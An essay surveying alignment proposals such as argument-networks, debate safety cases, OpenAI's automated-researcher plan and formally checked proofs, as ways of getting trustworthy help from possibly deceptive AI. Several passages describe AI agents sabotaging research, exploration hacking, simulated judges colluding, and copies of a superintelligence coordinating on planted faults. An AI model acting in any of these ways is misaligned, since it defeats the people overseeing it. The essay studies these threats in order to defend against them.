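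The search for contradictions could still help, because an AI can show that something is wrong without finding the flaw. A short network that uses the quick test to show that $N$ is not prime would also score well, and the two conclusions would contradict each other. This works only if the truth also has a high-scoring argument. If a false claim has a persuasive argument and its denial has none short enough to write down, the score-function shows no contradiction on that claim.

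### What a safety case for debate would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl's sketch of one, written with Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and the developers reset the centre after each run. They train the agent through debate and keep training it during use. To call it safe, they would have to show that it has learned to debate well, that debating well makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate its remaining mistakes.

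UK AISI does not think the argument is strong with current techniques. One gap is that a model might avoid certain good moves during training so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking). Barstad's scheme has a similar gap, since it needs AIs that always try their best. One of the institute's early ideas is to freeze the prover and train its opponent further. If the prover's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the prover was not avoiding good moves during its own training.

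The sketch also relies on simulated human judges, so it shares Barstad's problem of checking the simulation. A model that imitates a judge might deliberately misrepresent human opinion, perhaps colluding with the system under training. Biases shared by real judges will not average out the way their random errors should. UK AISI suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge, which is similar to Barstad's idea of excluding the kinds of step that fool reviewers.

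Experiments have not yet resolved much of this. In 2025 the institute noted that most of them used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates that split questions only a few levels deep. It did not know how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice, or whether training would reliably lead to good play. The sketch also assumes an AI that is not extremely superhuman and a setting in which a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster. These assumptions fit Barstad's guess about where debate would work best, but they leave the case Barstad cares most about largely unaddressed.

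### Can people judge isolated pieces?

Both factored cognition and argument-networks assume that people can do useful work on a small part of a problem. Alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked this assumption in a self-described uncharitable rant in 2022, arguing that anyone who has worked in a company knows how badly people divide up intellectual work. In one example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who knows both will usually get a better contract than the two of them together.

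Wentworth's experimental evidence came from the research organisation Ought, which in late 2018 had people solve programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed the work to someone who had not seen the problem before. According to a participant whom Wentworth quotes second-hand, people spent their time catching up and repeating work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. In Ought's own, milder summary, the relay solved some problems but was less efficient than one person working alone.

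Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long in relay. Shah still thought Wentworth's comparison with human organisations was too pessimistic, because copies of one AI could learn a shared way of working once and use it everywhere. Shah would also have expected much better results if each person had been given 30 minutes.

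Barstad was not surprised by Ought's result and would not have been surprised by a much better one. In *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, Barstad replies that judging a single node might take 30 to 60 minutes or longer, much of it spent learning what the terms mean. Checking every node about a piece of code might also take a person far longer than writing the code, but real people would review only a small fraction of the nodes, or none.

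A score-function could count only the judgments of people who are hard to fool, so the average reviewer would not matter either, but too small a group would make the predictions hard to test. Barstad thought that even if most arguments could not be broken into usable pieces, a small fraction might be enough, because there are often many ways to show the same thing.

These replies weaken the evidence from the relay, where people had to find a solution as well as understand one. Barstad's reviewers only check steps that an AI has prepared for them. But a commenter on Wentworth's post wrote that people on engineering teams constantly have to explain things to one another, because the best way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. Better preparation may not remove that need. If the safety of an AI design depends on many such connections, a reviewer may need to understand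 most of the design before any one step makes sense. Barstad was cautiously optimistic but conceded that an AI might be unable to split up some arguments, and agreed that nobody should rely on the strategy working.

### Proofs or drafts

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about alignment, raised a different objection, about the score-function, in a discussion with Barstad. Steiner had argued that RLHF, iterated amplification and debate all fail to solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing a training goal that captures what people want, because a system trained to win people's approval will exploit their systematic mistakes. Barstad offered argument-networks as an answer. Steiner's first impression was that the score-function was "doing a whole lot of work" and might only add complications to an approach that was wrong from the start.

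After reading further, Steiner rejected the idea that good arguments should convince people only of consistent claims. People often think by comparing arguments for and against a claim, and both can be worth hearing. He wanted AIs to use arguments as drafts, and denied that human evaluation of arguments could serve as ground truth, even under carefully chosen conditions.

Barstad asked what the alternative to arguments would be, since experiments, programs and mathematical proofs all need interpretation, and people interpret them through arguments. An argument may convince someone to accept a claim tentatively, or it may demonstrate that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Barstad called the second kind "firm" and wanted networks to consist almost entirely of such arguments. Networks could still include tentative reasoning, for example in a node concluding that $b$ follows from $a$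 under a particular principle for updating beliefs. The demand for consistency would exclude some good arguments, but Barstad accepted this because it makes the test for wiggle room possible.

Steiner's point about drafts is somewhat weaker here, because a network can record what follows from an assumption without treating the assumption as true. The point about ground truth is harder to answer. Barstad imagined a network more than 99.9% firm, with a few softer steps to connect the properties of a program to the behaviour people want from an aligned AI. In those softer steps, people have to decide what counts as aligned. If the conclusion depends on one soft step that has a 70% chance of being right, the argument cannot be more than 70% reliable, however firm the other steps are.

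## Using AI to do alignment research: amplification, OpenAI's plan and Barstad's route

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling start with systems too weak to need much trust, then use each system to help people oversee a slightly stronger one. OpenAI's plan of 2022 and 2023 focuses on the later point when an AI is about as capable as a human researcher. Barstad starts later still, with a superintelligence that may want to deceive its users, and asks them to trust only the outputs they can check.

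Barstad's opening post appeared two months before OpenAI's plan. Barstad is not known to have commented on the plan or compared the two.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

*Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by OpenAI's Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed training models with human feedback, then training models to help people evaluate other models' work, and eventually training models to do alignment research. The evaluation stage relied mainly on recursive reward modeling, which Leike had led the work on. In early results, people found 50% more flaws on average in a model's summaries when they read the model's own critical comments on them. The comments also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong.

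OpenAI thought a way to align AI of any strength would probably be very hard to find. It aimed instead for a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people, while human researchers spent more and more of their time reviewing its work. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and OpenAI expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people.

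This plan works only if alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, and if an AI can be useful before it is dangerous. OpenAI believed the first, but admitted that the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. It also warned that using AI assistants to help people evaluate other systems could amplify the assistants' subtle biases.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

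The announcement also described how the team would check the automated researcher. The team would use scalable oversight to provide a training signal on tasks that people could not judge, and would study how models generalize to tasks that nobody supervises. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

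Deliberately training misaligned models and Barstad's search for wiggle room both reward people for exposing a faulty check. OpenAI's testers would know which models they had corrupted, so they could count how many their methods missed, but they would learn less about kinds of misalignment that nobody had thought to create. Barstad's test doesn't require anyone to know where the fault is, but it misses errors that never lead to a contradiction.

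OpenAI also said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers. Barstad would want to know whether equally convincing arguments could support the opposite conclusion, especially if an AI had helped write them.

The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that a human-level alignment researcher would already be an AGI. Leike had described a related problem in March 2022, in a passage that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. Much daily alignment work resembles other machine-learning research, so by the time an AI can contribute significantly to alignment, it may also be automating the research that makes AI more powerful. The people checking its alignment work would then have less time before a stronger system arrived.

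### Programs instead of answers

Barstad would ask an untrusted AI for programs. In Barstad's simplest example, people who want good chess moves ask for a program that searches for them. If they asked for a move and an explanation instead, an AI with a reason to mislead them in that particular position could tailor its reply. The program has to work in every position, and people need not tell the AI which ones matter to them. They can inspect the code and play the program against other chess programs, perhaps giving it less computing power than its opponents. If it keeps winning, they have good evidence that it plays well, even if they don't trust the AI that wrote it.

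Such a program is an STV. "Specialized" means it handles a narrow range of tasks. "Transparent" means it is no harder to understand than it has to be, and any part nobody can read, such as a neural network, has a limited role. "Verifiable" means people can check its behaviour through formal proofs, tests of its parts or comparison with real data. Barstad treats all three as matters of degree and calls the concept blurry.

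An STV could still pass every test and misbehave later. Barstad compares this to a calculator with special circuitry for adding 237 and 418, which would look suspicious. Other STVs could look for such exceptions by trying to make the program simpler or more general. Barstad would also sometimes have the AI write only a high-level specification and leave the code to programs that people had already checked.

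Another safeguard is to obtain the same program in several ways and compare the results. People could ask separate copies of the AI to write it, some with a lot of background knowledge and others with very little, or use systems built on different principles. They could also write some versions themselves. If the programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that three programs each answer 1% of inputs wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on one input in a million. But if a tenth of each program's errors come from a mistaken assumption built into all three, they are all wrong on at least one input in a thousand, and probably give the same wrong answer.

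Barstad recognised that an AI would find it harder to plant matching faults in programs built on different principles, and harder still if another AI wrote some of them. But Barstad's main scenario may include only one superintelligence. Its copies could share a blind spot. If they also shared an aim, they might all choose the same false answer without communicating, because each could predict the others' choices. Programs written by people would be more independent, but people may not be able to write the ones they most need.

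STVs that pass these checks would help people check others. An early one might rewrite tangled code more clearly and prove that its behaviour had not changed. A computer could check the proof, and a single input on which the old and new versions behaved differently would refute the claim. People could then use this tool to read programs that had been too confusing to trust. Other STVs might predict which version of a program people would understand best, or how they would judge a step in an argument-network. Barstad hoped for a feedback loop in which each verified tool made it safe to ask for a wider range of things.

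Early in this process, the AI would have few ways to communicate. It might highlight suspicious lines of code or supply an input that makes a program fail, without writing any explanation. This is less restrictive than it sounds because an example input can itself be text, as the imaginary friend in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* points out.

Like amplification, this loop builds each step on the last, so an error in an early tool could let a bad program through later. It would leave people with programs designed for them to inspect, whereas amplification produces trained models whose inner workings may be unreadable. However, Barstad's route requires the containment to hold against a superintelligence from the first day.

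### Sudden takeoff and the power of checking

The choice of starting point comes partly from a disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, expected that AI might suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Paul Christiano expected a more gradual rise, in which AI systems would suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements well before they could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could double it, they could also greatly speed up alignment research.

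Barstad found both views plausible but had intuitions closer to Yudkowsky's, and gave this as part of the reason for studying how to get help from an AI after it has become catastrophically dangerous.

Barstad sided with Christiano on verification. In Christiano's account, Yudkowsky argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research well enough to use them safely. Christiano replied that in almost every field of R&D, checking work is much easier than producing it. Barstad thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated verification, but was bothered by not understanding why someone who had thought so deeply about alignment saw it so differently.

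Barstad's plan makes most sense if AI progress is sudden and people can check a superintelligence's work. If progress is gradual, they have less reason to start with an untrusted superintelligence, and if they can't check its work, they have little to gain from asking it for help.

However, Christiano's appeal to experience doesn't fully support the plan. Engineers usually check work by colleagues who want it to succeed, and even careless colleagues don't deliberately hide their errors. Barstad needs checking work to remain easier than producing it, even when the author is a superintelligence that may be trying to get errors past the checker. This is more plausible for a chess program, which can be tested in games, than for an essay on why a new AI is safe.

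Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also disagreed with OpenAI's approach but praised the company for publishing it. Rob, a co-worker who wrote up their view, called the approach a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI", a description that fits Barstad's route even better.

### Delegating work that nobody understands

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* challenges the assumption that people can recognise good alignment research. It opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert cannot convince the client that the request makes no sense.

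Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They might misunderstand its answers, and they could not reliably train it to think like an expert because they can't tell expert work from confident nonsense. Worst of all, they would often not notice when something had gone wrong, so they could not fix it by trial and error.

In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would be likely to follow that question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly reports this. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although the answer has no particular connection to what the action would do.

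Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler, but the example shows that an AI can mislead people who have misunderstood what they asked for, even if every check for dishonesty works. He therefore advised learning more about the hardest parts of alignment, since even partial understanding makes such mistakes less likely. OpenAI also needed people who understood machine learning, and in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) Leike said he was particularly interested in hiring researchers and engineers who had not worked much on alignment. Wentworth's argument suggests that the team's progress would depend heavily on the experienced alignment researchers these hires would be joining.

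One commenter thought the argument proved too much, because most office work is delegated, often to people with skills the manager lacks. A later reviewer argued similarly that if recognising a good idea were no easier than inventing it, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince others than someone who got it wrong. The reviewer still saw a serious gap, because people can train an AI to give correct and useful explanations on subjects they understand but may have no way to test whether it still does so on alignment.

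Wentworth's argument seems weaker in cases like the chess program. A poor player can tell that a program plays well by watching it beat strong opponents, without understanding its moves. Some alignment work has similar tests, such as whether a tool finds a fault that researchers planted in a model. But no safe test shows directly how a superintelligence would behave once it was free to act, so the client's own understanding matters much more there.

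### The end of the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team published its first research paper in December 2023, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported. In it, Collin Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalization, or what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. They used a small model to represent people and a larger one to represent a superintelligence. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and they trained the larger model on those labels.

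The stronger models consistently did better than their supervisors. When a model at about GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4, and the training method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Simpler training left much more of GPT-4's ability unused. These results gave some hope that a model can learn the intended task without copying all its supervisor's mistakes. However, a superintelligence may be more likely to copy human errors than GPT-4 was to copy GPT-2's, because human errors will appear throughout its training data.

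The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of these people said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

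After Leike resigned, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing the models it was developing. By August, Schulman, Wu and Burns had also left (Fortune, 2024), so OpenAI had lost all three people who wrote the 2022 plan: Leike, Schulman and Wu.

The team's end is weak evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher could work, because OpenAI never gave the plan the resources it had promised. It does show that a company can withdraw support from such a project long before it could finish. Barstad's route would require more restraint, because the developers would have to keep a superintelligence isolated, and mostly unused, while competitors caught up. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* Barstad wrote that the techniques seemed to have good odds of solving alignment in theory but not necessarily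 in practice, partly because containment is also a social and organisational problem.

### Proofs that nobody has to take on trust

Early evidence for one part of Barstad's approach came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean.

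To rely on such a proof, people have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. They don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or follow its reasoning. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and mathematicians seldom disagree about what an Olympiad problem means. Under these conditions, people can get a reliable answer from an AI even if they know nothing about its aims.

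Alignment problems rarely come with such a statement. John Maxwell raised this problem in a 2022 comment on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, doubting that machine-checkable proofs would be very useful because the hard part is often finding the right specification. Maxwell also thought that finding the specification would be harder to delegate to an unfriendly AI than writing the proof.

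Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That omission is easy to see, but nobody knows how to write the full list of requirements for an AI that is supposed to act in people's interests.

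STVs could help with part of this. Barstad suggested tools that take a description of a program and search for a second program that fits the description but behaves very differently. For sorting, such a tool would soon find the program that returns an empty list, and people would see that they had left something out of the description. It could reveal an ambiguity in a description of an aligned AI in the same way, but people would still have to decide which behaviour they wanted. If they didn't understand why the difference mattered, they would be in the same position as Wentworth's client.

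People could also ask for proofs of more limited properties. In a comment under *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, Barstad asked whether someone could prove that one part of an AI considers only certain aspects of a subject, and does not take others into account indirectly. Such a proof could rule out some ways for the AI to cause harm, though it would not show that the AI was aligned. The property would still be difficult to specify, because someone would have to define what it means for a program to take something into account.

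### Help that arrives gradually

By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. This is closer to what Christiano expected than to Barstad's main scenario. Developers have had years to learn from weaker systems, and they read their models' output every day, whereas Barstad wanted people to see as little as possible of what a superintelligence wrote.

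Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that help with alignment will come in time. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that the difficulty of evaluating AI work also slows research on making AI more capable, so companies have commercial reasons to solve it. But mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment. If AI research speeds up sharply, good methods for evaluating work across the sciences may also arrive too late.

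A sudden jump could therefore still leave developers with a superintelligence they do not trust, but they would already have proof checkers, code-analysis tools and predictors of human judgment that people had built and tested with the help of weaker AI. Barstad's comparisons would then be more informative, because some of the programs would not come from the superintelligence.
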